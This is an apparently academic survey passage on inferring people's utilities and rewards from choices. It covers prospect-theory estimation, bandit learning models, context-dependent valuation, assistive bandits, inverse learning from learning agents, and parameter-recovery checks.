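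log L(a, λ, γ, β) = Σ log P(observed choice)

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameter values that make this sum as large as possible.

For example, suppose someone chooses a 5% chance of $100 over a sure $8, a sure $12 over the same gamble, and a sure $45 over an even chance of $100. With a = 0.88, γ = 0.61 and β = 1, these choices have probabilities of 0.79, 0.79 and 0.99, so the likelihood is their product, 0.62. Without probability weighting, a power curve can't give a likelihood above 0.5. Its exponent would have to be above 1.19 to rank the 5% gamble above $8 and below 0.87 to rank $45 above the even chance, so at least one of those two choices always has a probability of a half or less.

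The gambles must vary enough to separate the effects of the parameters. These three contain no losses, so the likelihood of the choices is the same for every λ. If someone refuses every gamble that contains a loss, the likelihood keeps rising as λ grows, and maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of λ.

### Hierarchical Bayes

Analysts with only a few choices per person often turn to hierarchical Bayes, which uses the rest of the group to rein in extreme estimates. It assumes that each person's parameters, θ_i, come from a population with mean μ and spread σ, and estimates the people and the population together:

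P(all θ, μ, σ | choices) ∝ P(μ, σ) × Π P(θ_i | μ, σ) × P(choices of i | θ_i)

The product runs over the people in the study. This posterior rarely has a simple formula, so a computer draws thousands of samples from it. The spread of the samples shows how uncertain each estimate is.

Suppose one person's choices suggest λ = 5 with a standard error of 2, while the group has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If both distributions are bell-shaped, each source counts in proportion to one over its variance, and the combined estimate is

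(5/4 + 2/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 2.6

If further choices point to the same value and reduce the standard error to 0.5, the estimate rises to 4.4. Pulling individual estimates towards the group average like this usually reduces the average error, but it can mislead an assistant that serves an unusual person. If someone really weighs losses five times as heavily as gains, their estimate will stay fairly close to the group average until enough choices accumulate. Neither method guarantees reliable estimates, so researchers have to check reliability by simulation.

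### Measuring utility without a weighting function

Both methods need a formula for w(p), and if the formula is wrong, some of the error ends up in the utility curve. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed the tradeoff method, which uses a particular series of questions to measure utility without such a formula.

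In one of their experiments, people imagined investing abroad just before an election between two candidates. The existing investment pays 80 if candidate 1 wins and 100 if candidate 2 wins, in thousands of marks or guilders. The new investment pays only 10 if candidate 1 wins. People say how much it must pay if candidate 2 wins to be as attractive as the existing one, and this amount is x₁. The experimenter then replaces the 100 with x₁ and asks again, which gives x₂, and so on.

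Let W be the decision weight a person puts on candidate 2 winning. All the amounts are gains, and candidate 2's victory always brings the larger payment, so under cumulative prospect theory the two answers imply

W × [u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − W) × [u(80) − u(10)]
W × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − W) × [u(80) − u(10)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so W drops out and u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100). Each answer exceeds the last by the same amount of utility. The experimenter doesn't need to know W, or even the candidates' chances, as long as the person weighs them the same way throughout.

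Two people might both have the utility curve x^0.88 and believe the candidates have even chances. One gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 and answers 214 and then 335. The other gives it a weight of 0.5 and answers 182 and then 268. Both sequences are equally spaced in utility, so the method finds the same curve for both people.

Among 13 finance researchers, the average answers were 215, 345, 503 and 709. The steps grow from 115 to 206, so it takes more and more money to add the same amount of utility.

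Wakker and Deneffe ran a similar experiment about years of life after an operation, starting from 6 years. The average answers of the 41 people they kept in the analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. By this measure, 17.0 years lies halfway in utility between 6 and 31.5. Under expected utility, a person should therefore find 17 years for certain as good as an even chance of 31.5 or 6 years.

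Wakker and Deneffe put this kind of question to 20 of the participants, using each person's own earlier answers, and these participants required on average a 70% chance of the longer life. Taken at face value, that answer implies a utility of 0.70 for 17 years on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the tradeoff answers imply 0.50. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function gives a probability of about 65% a weight of one half, so distorted probabilities could explain most of the gap. In the investment experiment, the required chance was 56%, so the gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

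In the tradeoff method, an error in x₁ carries over into every later answer. Wakker and Deneffe also had to drop 13 of the 54 people in the life experiment, nine because their answers were inconsistent, incomplete or missing, and four because no lifespan was long enough to satisfy them in the last question. The method needs specially designed questions, so it can't be applied to a log of past choices.

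Once the utilities are known, researchers can infer the weights from further questions. If the utility of 17 years is halfway between those of the two extremes, the probability at which someone switches from 17 certain years to the gamble must have a decision weight of one half. Blavatskyy credits Abdellaoui and, separately, Bleichrodt and Pinto with extending the tradeoff method in 2000 to measure both functions.

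### From gambles to sequences of actions

In a laboratory gamble, people are told the odds, but in driving or investing, the odds of the final outcome depend on what the person does along the way. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, apply the cumulative formula to the total outcome of a policy, such as travellers' delays under a traffic-light schedule. Their algorithm simulates the policy many times, sorts the outcomes and weights each one by its rank.

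The weighting function is steep near zero, so this takes many simulations. Their bound implies that when γ = 0.61, halving the error takes about ten times as many simulations, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. They look for a policy that suits people whose utilities and weights are already known, whereas the inverse problem is to work out those utilities from behaviour.

In 2017 Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues addressed part of this inverse problem in *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, a person compares what an action brings (the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to) with what they expected. The difference passes through a prospect-theory value function, so anything better than expected counts as a gain. The model has no probability weighting. The person picks actions by a softmax rule,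 and the algorithm adjusts the value function's parameters step by step to increase the likelihood of the observed actions.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated journeys across a grid, where riskier routes could bring larger rewards. They gave the algorithm the rewards, β and the discount factor, so it had to estimate only the shape of the value function. In every case, the learned model's most likely route matched the true one. But the reported errors measure the distance between choice probabilities, not parameters, so they don't show that the algorithm found the right parameters.

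Another of their simulations suggests that a model can match an agent's behavior well even when its utility function is wrong. They generated journeys from an agent with a prospect-theory value function and fitted an exponential function to them. The fitted model reproduced the agent's most likely path exactly. A second example used real prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company, but again simulated the passengers' choices.

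In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) also infer the rewards. They simulate two people leaving a room by different doors, each trying to predict the other. A level-1 person expects the other to give way, and a level-2 person expects the other to be at level 1. Two level-1 people therefore tend to collide. Prospect theory's probability weighting makes them more cautious, because each underweights the high probability that the other will yield. An observer who ignored this could mistake their caution for a dislike of the part of the room they avoid.

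From 100 simulated pairs of journeys, the algorithm estimates each person's 25 reward values, weighting parameter γ and level of reasoning. The estimated rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a standard method that assumes people maximise expected reward. The algorithm identified the level of reasoning correctly 86% of the time for one person and 92% for the other.

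This comparison favours the new method, because the simulated people followed exactly the model it assumes. The standard method also lacks the levels of reasoning, so we can't attribute the improvement to prospect theory alone. Every reward in the simulation was positive, so the comparison didn't test loss aversion.

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep the true probabilities and represent attitudes to risk with a utility function U of the total reward. They assume that a person chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of U, so earlier winnings can affect later choices. For example, someone may take a safe €50 when they have earned nothing, but gamble on €150 or nothing when they have already made €1,000. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with money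 as the reward, and 10 said they would act differently in the same situation depending on how much they had already earned. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people don't do this.

To infer U, Lazzati and Metelli measure how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under each candidate utility:

shortfall(U) = best achievable expected U − expected U of the observed behaviour

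A candidate U fits perfectly if its shortfall is zero. One of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms tests whether a candidate's shortfall is small enough, and another gradually adjusts U to reduce it. Many utilities can have zero shortfall in a single environment, and they prove that two such utilities can lead to entirely different policies in another environment. Observing optimal behaviour in every possible environment would identify U uniquely, much as Amin and Singh found for rewards. Both algorithms require a known reward, and Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem of learning the reward and U together to future work.

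## Fitting rewards to repeated choices by someone who is learning

In a gamble experiment, people read the odds before they choose, but someone looking for a good restaurant in a new city has to try a few. Their early choices reveal little about their tastes because they don't yet know which restaurants they like. Psychologists study this situation with repeated-choice experiments called bandit tasks, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits").

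The standard model of bandit behaviour is a simple form of Q-learning. The person keeps an estimate Q of what each option is worth. After receiving a payoff r from an option, the person moves its estimate part of the way towards r:

Q_new = Q_old + η(r − Q_old)

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that the person closes. The estimates for the other options do not change. The person then chooses by the softmax rule, with Q in place of utility. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* explains that people can differ in how much weight they give to new information and in how sensitive they are to differences in value. Here, η measures the first trait and β measures the second.

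Suppose an option's estimate starts at 0, η is 0.3, and the option pays 1 on its first trial and 0 on its second:

after the first trial: 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3
after the second trial: 0.3 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.21

If β is 5 and the only alternative has an estimate of 0, the person now chooses this option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.21)) = 0.74. An analyst can estimate η and β by maximum likelihood, applying this calculation to the person's whole record of choices and payoffs.

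As with gambles, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The estimates become 0.6 and then 0.42, and 2.5 × 0.42 is still 1.05.

Adding 7 to every payoff changes the model's behaviour unless the starting estimates also rise by 7. If they stay at 0, an untried option looks much worse than one that has just paid 7. An analyst who starts every estimate at 0 is therefore assuming something about what the person expects from an option they have never tried.

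The learning rate η and β are hard to estimate separately. After an option gives a single payoff of 1, a person with η = 0.3 and β = 5 has log-odds of 1.5 in favour of choosing it again, and so does a person with η = 0.5 and β = 3. If the next payoff is 0, the first person then chooses the option with probability 0.74 and the second with probability 0.68. Detecting a difference that small takes many choices, so researchers use simulations to check how reliable their learning-rate estimates are.

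### Common extensions

Many models use one learning rate for good news (payoffs above the estimate) and another for bad news. If an option pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, its estimate hovers around 0.5 under a single learning rate. With a rate of 0.3 for good news and 0.1 for bad news, it hovers around 0.75, where upward and downward corrections balance. Someone with these two rates will tend to prefer the option to a sure 0.6, and an analyst who allows for only one learning rate could conclude that they enjoy risk.

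A second extension is habit. The model gives each option a habit strength H, which rises towards 1 when the person chooses the option and falls towards 0 when they choose something else. The log-odds of choosing A over B become

β × (Q_A − Q_B) + κ × (H_A − H_B)

where κ measures the pull of repetition. If β is 5 and κ is 1.05, a fully formed habit has the same effect on choice as a gap of 0.21 between the estimates. An analyst who leaves habit out will explain the repetition by giving the option too high a value.

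Other extensions account for exploration, where a person may try an option because they know little about it. One adds a bonus to each option's estimated payoff and shrinks that bonus every time the person tries the option. In another, Thompson sampling, the person has a probability distribution for each option's average payoff, draws one value at random from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. If one option is known to pay 0.6 on average, and an untried option's average is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, Thompson sampling selects the untried option 40% of the time, although its expected payoff is only 0.5.

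A softmax chooser with β of about 4 would also select the new option 40% of the time, but the two models' later choices differ. If the new option wins half of its next 100 trials, Thompson sampling selects it only about 2% of the time, because a true average above 0.6 has become unlikely. The softmax chooser's estimate is still 0.5, so it keeps selecting the new option 40% of the time and, unlike Thompson sampling, makes a lasting error.

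### When the payoffs are the unknown

In the laboratory, the experimenter sets and records the payoffs, assumes that everyone values a given sum of money equally, and tries to infer the learning rule. In value learning, the aim is instead to infer what each payoff is worth to the person, and the learning rule matters only because it complicates that inference.

In *What do we actually want to experience?*, participants chose between abstract images and saw an emotional picture after each choice. Nobody told them how choices and pictures were connected, or which pictures to aim for. The researchers knew which picture followed each choice but not how much the participant valued it, so they used a Q-learning model to infer that value from the choices.

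Suppose someone starts out indifferent between two images, chooses one, is shown a picture as the reward, and then chooses the same image again with probability 0.74. The log-odds of choosing that image have risen by 1.05, which equals β × η × r, where η is the learning rate and r is the picture's reward. If β is 5 and η is 0.3, the reward is 0.7. If η is actually 0.6, the reward is only 0.35, so an error in the learning rate causes an error in the inferred reward. The ratio of two pictures' rewards doesn't depend on the values of η and β, as long as they are the same for both pictures. If another picture would have raised the log-odds by 2.1, its reward is twice as large.

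*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) makes a similar simplification for a machine that assists a person. The machine can see which class of reward each choice brings, so it only has to learn the person's preferences among a few classes, rather than among the options themselves.

The hardest case is when the observer sees only the choices. The psychologists who fit learning models and the computer scientists who study this inverse problem seem to know little of each other's work. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) names only one earlier work that directly addresses the inverse problem for bandits, although at least two others had appeared, in 2019 and 2021.

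### Values that depend on the alternatives

In experiments, what people learn about an option's payoff depends on what was offered beside it, contrary to the standard model's assumption. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn about eight symbols that always appeared in the same four pairs. In one pair, the better symbol won €1 on 75% of trials and the worse symbol on 25%. Another pair had the same probabilities but a prize of 10 cents. The other two pairs involved losses, of €1 in one and 10 cents in the other, and the better symbol lost less often. The participants then chose between the symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback.

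| Symbol | Chance of outcome | Average payoff | Average on a fully relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the €1 pair | 75% win €1 | 75 cents | 0.75 |
| Worse of the €1 pair | 25% win €1 | 25 cents | 0.25 |
| Better of the 10-cent pair | 75% win 10 cents | 7.5 cents | 0.75 |
| Worse of the 10-cent pair | 25% win 10 cents | 2.5 cents | 0.25 |
| Better of the 10-cent loss pair | 25% lose 10 cents | −2.5 cents | 0.75 |

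The participants chose the symbol worth 7.5 cents in 71% of the test trials in which it appeared, and the symbol worth 25 cents in only 41%. They also chose the 7.5-cent symbol more often when the two appeared together. On a fully relative scale, the better outcome in each pair counts as 1 and the worse outcome as 0, whatever the amounts, so the 7.5-cent symbol is worth 0.75 and the 25-cent symbol 0.25.

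People's behaviour was only partly relative. The model that fitted best overall mixes the two scales, giving weight ω to the relative reward and 1 − ω to the amount in euros. Under this model, the symbol worth 7.5 cents has a higher value than the one worth 25 cents once ω exceeds about 0.26.

A sharply flattening utility curve could also explain this reversal. If winning €1 feels less than three times as good as winning 10 cents, a 75% chance of the small prize is better than a 25% chance of the large one. Bavard and colleagues tested such a model. It fitted slightly better than the mixed model among the 20 people in their first experiment, but clearly worse among the 40 in the second.

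Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with any utility curve. People chose a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that won 2.5 cents on average. Both symbols had a 75% chance of no change and a 25% chance of a loss or a win, respectively. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the winning symbol, but the losing symbol had been the better one of its pair.

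Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, used eight experiments with 500 people to find out how the rescaling works. They compared two formulas:

range normalization: (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)
divisive normalization: R / (sum of the rewards on offer)

The options in one set gave 86, 50 and 14 points on average, and those in another gave 50, 32 and 14. Range normalization gives the 50-point option a value of 0.5 in the first set and 1 in the second. Participants did choose it less often when they had learned about it alongside the 86-point option. The divisive formula also predicts that a top option loses value when it has two competitors instead of one, but this did not happen. Range normalization doesn't fully explain the choices either. People still preferred 86-point options to 50-point options that had been the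 best of their set, and they valued the middle options almost as little as the worst ones.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, argue that most of the effect is habit. In one of their tasks, the symbols in one pair are rewarded on 70% and 50% of trials, and those in another pair on 70% and 20%. The 70% symbol in the second pair is easier to recognise as the better one, so people choose it more often during learning, and the habit carries over into the test. Across 15 datasets, six of them from earlier studies (including both of those just described), a model that combines ordinary reward learning with repetition fitted better than every alternative they tried.

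A third account holds that people get an extra, internal reward for reaching their own goal of picking the best option available. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* compared this account with range adaptation. In one dataset, the internal-reward model fit 45% of participants best and range adaptation fit 52% best.

The behaviour is easier to establish than its cause. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* again found that people chose poorly when the more valuable of two symbols had been the worse one in its original pair. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* applies the same test to language models.

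An AI system that acts on someone's behalf should respond to the reversal according to its cause. If habit explains it, the person's estimates may be accurate, and the system should remove the effect of habit and use the estimates that remain. If people store relative values, their estimates are distorted, and the system has to reconstruct the absolute payoffs from information about the original sets of options. If people enjoy picking the best of a set, that enjoyment is arguably part of what they want, though they may not get it again when the same option appears alongside different ones.

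### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that chooses for a person who is still learning the rewards of the options. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the robot selects that option or a different one. The person sees the resulting reward but the robot does not, so the robot can infer the rewards only from how the suggestions change.

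If the person already knows the rewards and makes occasional random errors, the robot can select whichever option the person has suggested most often. It will then make only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the task lasts. The same strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning the rewards. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one gives 0.8 on average but happens to give 0 on its first trial. A person who always picks the option with the highest average reward so far will go back to the familiar one. The robot will select it too, because it receives a growing majority of the suggestions, and neither of them will learn that the unfamiliar option is better.

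Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap, assuming only that the person suggests the option with the best record more often than any other. The robot tries every option on a fixed schedule, less and less often, and otherwise selects the option the person has suggested most. The scheduled trials give the person enough experience of each option to estimate its reward accurately, and their suggestions then lead the robot to the best one.

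A poor learner can be easy to help. Some people follow win-stay-lose-shift, repeating an option if it has just paid 1 and switching if it has just paid 0. They never settle on the best option when choosing alone. But a robot can infer the last payoff exactly from each suggestion they make, so it can run the best available learning algorithm as if it had seen the payoffs itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and robot together lost 3.5 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option, and the best unassisted strategy lost 3.2.

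The simulations also tested robots that ignore learning. With three of the five learning rules, a robot that assumed the simulated person already knew the rewards often gave the true rewards a lower probability after watching five choices than before it saw any. One of these rules picks the option with the best record 90% of the time and a random option otherwise. A robot trained to assist this learner added 2.1 units of reward over 50 rounds, while a robot trained on someone who knows the rewards reduced the reward by almost 4.

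Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. A robot trained to help someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift made the 90% learner slightly worse off. The reverse mistake was harmless, and the robot trained on the 90% learner improved the results of four of the five learning rules. No robot improved the fifth, which was already nearly optimal. These experiments used simple programs in place of people, so the results don't show which assumptions would be safe with real people.

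### How exploration reveals the size of a preference

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* how an observer can recover rewards from a learner's choices alone. Someone who already knows the best option and always picks it reveals nothing about how much worse the others are. A learner has to try the others first, and a good learner gives up on a very bad option sooner than on one that is nearly as good as the best.

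In one learning algorithm, successive elimination, the learner tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average falls clearly behind the leader's. "Clearly" means by more than 2C, where C is a margin of error that shrinks with the number n of times the learner has tried the option:

C = √(2 log T / n)

Here T is the total number of rounds. When the learner drops an option, the gap between the averages has just exceeded 2C, so an observer who knows the algorithm can estimate the gap as 2C. If T is 10,000 and the learner drops an option after 200 tries, C is 0.30 and the estimated gap is 0.61. If the learner drops it after 800 tries, the estimated gap is 0.30, because quadrupling the number of tries halves the estimate.

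A similar calculation works for a learner who adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The observer finds the last time the learner tried the worse option before returning to the best one. The two totals must have been almost equal then, so the gap between the averages is about the difference between the two bonuses.

Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than these methods. If the learner tries an option n times, the error in any estimate of its reward shrinks no faster than 1/√n, because even someone who saw all n payoffs would face that limit. Their estimates come within a logarithmic factor of it. Rewards are therefore easier to estimate when the learner tries bad options more often, and the worst options' rewards are the hardest to estimate because a good learner abandons those options first.

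The observer has to know the learner's algorithm in some detail. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one with the best average. This learner does well in the long run, but its trials follow the same pattern whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns which option came out best but not by how much. A general formula that estimates the gap between an option and the best one from the number of tries, without using the details of the algorithm, also fails, and its error doesn't shrink with more rounds. If the observer knows the type of algorithm but not the constants in its margin of error, the observer can still recover the gaps up to a common scale, and can say, for example, that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

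Guo and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on searches for the best way to charge a battery, where the reward was the battery's lifetime. In each case, the learner was a known algorithm. People don't follow a known algorithm, and the method doesn't yet handle the randomness they add to their choices.

### What vanishing regret reveals

Economists had tried to assume less about the learner. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) use advertisers' bids in repeated auctions to infer how much they value a click. They assume only that the advertisers' regret vanishes, which means that their average shortfall per auction, compared with the best fixed bid, goes to zero.

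For example, suppose a low bid brings 2 clicks for $2, a middle bid 5 clicks for $11 and a high bid 6 clicks for $16. An advertiser who settles on the middle bid must value a click at between $3 and $5, because the low bid would be better below $3 and the high bid would be better above $5. With more possible bids, the range narrows. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) estimates the values of 120 human bidders by finding the value that minimises each bidder's regret. This gave a single value for every bidder except one, whose value could lie anywhere from 49 to 52. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, apply a softmax-like model of noisy choice to the regret of the whole sequence. They test the method on experiments in which the experimenters had set each player's true value, so the estimates could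 be checked against it.

Rewards are easier to infer in ad auctions than in bandit tasks, where each option has its own unknown reward. In an auction, the observer knows how many clicks each bid would have brought and at what price, so the reward of every bid depends on a single unknown, the value of a click to the bidder.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can infer from vanishing regret in this harder case. The observer sees every action but none of the rewards, and predicts the reward function after each step. One of their examples is a service that recommends films to someone who is still learning which films they like.

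The best action turns out to be easy to learn. The observer predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the learner did last and 0 for everything else. Acting on this prediction means copying the learner one step late. Over T steps, the observer therefore loses at most as much as the learner, plus at most 1 for the first step, when there is nothing to copy:

observer's total loss ≤ 1 + f(T)

where f(T) is the limit on the learner's regret, with rewards between 0 and 1. If f(T) is √T, the total loss after 10,000 steps is at most 101, or about 0.01 per step. The same trick works when the situation changes from step to step. The observer copies what the learner last did in the same situation, and the 1 in the formula becomes the number of possible situations.

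An observer can't always infer the sizes of the rewards from the learner's choices. In the proof, a learner picks the first action every time. With two actions, this learner has zero regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and also if they are ½ and ½. The observer sees identical behaviour in both cases, so must make the same prediction. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, so any prediction is at least 0.35 away from one of them. This minimum error applies at every step, so more data can't remove it.

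The general claim would still fail if the learner had to explore and so could not avoid the second action by luck. Guo and colleagues' learner explores on a fixed schedule and then commits to one action. Its regret vanishes whatever the rewards are, but an observer cannot infer the sizes of the rewards from its choices. To do that, the observer needs to know how the learner's exploration depends on the rewards.

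A recommendation service that has inferred only the best action can keep suggesting thrillers to someone who likes them most, but it can't predict whether they would prefer a sure comedy to an even chance of a thriller or a documentary. That depends on how much more they like some of these genres than others.

### Learners who settle into softmax choice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a positive result for a second kind of learner, which chooses by the softmax rule from estimates that converge to the true rewards. With a fixed β, this learner keeps picking worse options at a steady rate, so its regret doesn't vanish, and how often it picks each one shows how bad that option is.

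The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option and inverts the softmax rule:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (log frequency of a − average log frequency) + constant

The constant sets the zero point of the reward scale. If the learner picks one of two options 74% of the time and β is 5, the log-odds of that choice are about 1.05, so the estimated difference in reward between the options is 1.05/5, or 0.21.

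The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is sampling error. The observed frequencies differ from the learner's average choice probabilities by chance, and this difference shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t choices. The second is the learner's own error. Early choices reflect poor estimates, but the learner's estimates converge, so the early choices count for less and less in the average. Both parts concern probabilities, and the last step converts them into rewards. This step divides by the smallest choice probability, p_min, because a small error in a tiny probability is a large error in its logarithm:

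error in any reward ≤ (2 / (β × p_min)) × sampling error + (1 / p_min) × f(t) / t

Here f(t) limits the total error in the learner's estimates up to step t.

Dividing by p_min can make the guarantee very weak. Suppose two options have rewards that differ by 1, and the learner's estimates are correct from the start. After 10,000 choices, with 95% confidence, the formula limits the error to about 0.39 if β is 1. If β is 5, the learner picks the worse option less than 1% of the time, and the limit is about 3.1, which is larger than the gap itself. The actual error would be much smaller, because the learner would still pick the worse option about 67 times, enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could tighten the limit.

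The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold. The observer must know β, which must stay constant while the person learns. The learner's estimates must converge to the true rewards, but people who store relative values may converge to something else. Even the standard Q-learning model violates this assumption when payoffs are random. With η = 0.3 and an option that pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.21. The theorems assume fixed payoffs, and whether they extend to random ones is an open question.

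Two further claims are conjectures about how well the observer can predict the learner's eventual softmax behaviour. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first conjecture is that some method keeps the total divergence over T steps within a constant multiple of β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. The second is a similar limit for tasks in which the situation changes, and this limit also depends on the number of situations. Either would mean that the average error per step goes to zero as T grows. Neither limit contains p_min, so the guarantee would not break down when the learner rarely picks some option.

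*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tries to recover the learner's own running estimates of the rewards instead of the true averages. In its example, an observer watches a friend play slot machines, knowing that she uses some strategy with vanishing regret but not which one. To recover her estimates, the paper defines a class of randomised strategies in which a simple formula links the estimates to the choice probabilities. Her estimates drive her choices, and without other information they are all that her choices can reveal about the rewards. If the best machine has paid her poorly so far, the observer will correctly infer that she has a low estimate of it.

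## Checking that the parameters can be recovered

A fitting program returns a value for every parameter, even when the choices contain almost no information about some of them. An analyst who gets λ = 2.3 can't tell from the number alone whether 1.4 would have fitted nearly as well. Because a real person's true value is unknown, the analyst can't check the estimate against it. In a parameter recovery study, the analyst instead simulates choices from known parameter values and checks whether the fitting procedure recovers those values.

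### The procedure

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the steps for learning models, and the same steps work for gambles:

1. Choose the true parameters. Their range should match earlier studies, or the values fitted to the real data if those already exist. For a new model, the range should be wide.
2. Simulate the planned experiment, with the same number of trials and the same options that real participants will see.
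3. Fit the model to the simulated choices. The search for the maximum likelihood can stop at a local peak, so it should start from several random points.
4. Plot the estimates against the true values. A correlation coefficient alone can hide a constant bias, or a range in which recovery fails.
5. Look at the correlations between the estimates. If the analyst drew two parameters independently but their estimates rise and fall together, the parameters are trading off.
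6. Test model recovery. Simulate data from every candidate model, fit every candidate to each dataset and count how often the right one wins.
7. After fitting the real data, simulate choices from the fitted model and check that they show the patterns in the real ones. Statisticians call this a predictive check.

Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 learners, each making 1,000 choices between an option rewarded on 20% of trials and one rewarded on 80%. The estimates of the learning rate η and the consistency β agreed fairly well with the true values. The estimates of β were best when β was between 1 and 10, and η was harder to recover when β was outside that range.

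This follows from the softmax rule. Once its estimates have settled near 0.2 and 0.8, a learner with β = 10 picks the worse option two or three times in 1,000 choices, and one with β = 20 almost never does. There is then very little in the choices to distinguish a β of 20 from a β of 40. At the other extreme, a learner with β near 0 hardly uses its estimates, so its choices contain little information about how those estimates change.

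Within the good range, a change in η can still offset a change in β. The two learners compared earlier, who differed in both parameters, had choice probabilities of 0.74 and 0.68 after two payoffs. An analyst needs more than 200 choices in that exact situation to tell those probabilities apart by two standard errors.

Model recovery can fail even when the data look plentiful. Wilson and Collins compared five models of the same bandit task using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each of its k parameters:

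BIC = −2 log L + k log T

With T = 1,000 choices, log T is 6.9, so an extra parameter improves a model's score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5. The model with the most parameters combined reward learning with habit. When the simulated choosers were fairly erratic, it was selected for only 30% of the datasets it had generated. When the random-choice model was selected, the probability that it had generated the data was just 54%, assuming all five models were equally likely beforehand. Adding 1 to every consistency parameter made the models much easier to tell apart.

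Predictive checks can also reveal when a model predicts individual choices well but fails to reproduce the learner's behavior in simulation. Wilson and Collins describe an example by Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner faces a task where the good option sometimes becomes the bad one. A model that only repeats past choices predicts this learner's next choice better than win-stay-lose-shift does, because the learner tends to repeat its choices. But the repetition model ignores rewards, so when simulated on its own, it never adapts to the reversal. An analyst who wanted to infer the learner's rewards and selected a model by its fit would therefore have chosen one that doesn't include rewards.

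Wilson and Collins stress that even perfect recovery is a best case, because the simulated choosers obey the model exactly. A recovery study detects data that are too weak to estimate the model's parameters, and a later section covers models that are wrong. The two problems can overlap. In another of Wilson and Collins's simulations, learners slightly preferred the left-hand option, and including that preference in the model greatly improved the recovery of both η and β.

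### Loss aversion against curvature

Suppose a woman is indifferent to a coin flip that wins her $200 or loses her $100. If wins and losses get the same decision weight w, prospect theory implies

w × 200^a = w × λ × 100^a, so λ = 2^a

One answer can't determine two parameters, because every point on this curve fits it. More coin flips of the same kind don't help much. If she is indifferent about taking a flip that wins $400 or loses $200, the equation is again λ = 2^a, because with a power function the indifference point depends only on the ratio of the amounts. Curvature affects how quickly her choices become more consistent as the stakes grow, since doubling both amounts multiplies the difference in value by 2^a. But an analyst can use this to estimate a only by assuming that β is the same at every stake.

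A gamble without losses distinguishes between the tied parameter settings, because λ doesn't affect how she values it. The last column below shows what a 50% chance of $200 is worth to her if she doesn't distort probabilities.

| Curvature a | λ implied by the coin flip | Sure amount worth a 50% chance of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | $100 |
| 0.88 | 1.84 | $91 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | $50 |

An assistant that had seen only her coin flips would give the same advice about all further flips of that kind, whichever row it used. But given a choice between a sure $80 and a 50% chance of $200, it would take the gamble under the first two rows and the $80 under the third.

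If she may also distort probabilities, different combinations of curvature and decision weight can explain her answer to the new question equally well. Suppose she says that the 50% chance of $200 is worth $75. This fits a curvature of 0.88 with a decision weight of 0.42, but also a curvature of 0.70 with a weight of 0.50. The analyst can ask about a coin flip between $200 and $100, which is worth $141 under the first explanation and $147 under the second. Because these values differ by only $6, the analyst would need many such questions to tell the explanations apart if the person's answers are a little erratic. Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff questions measure the curvature without involving the weight.

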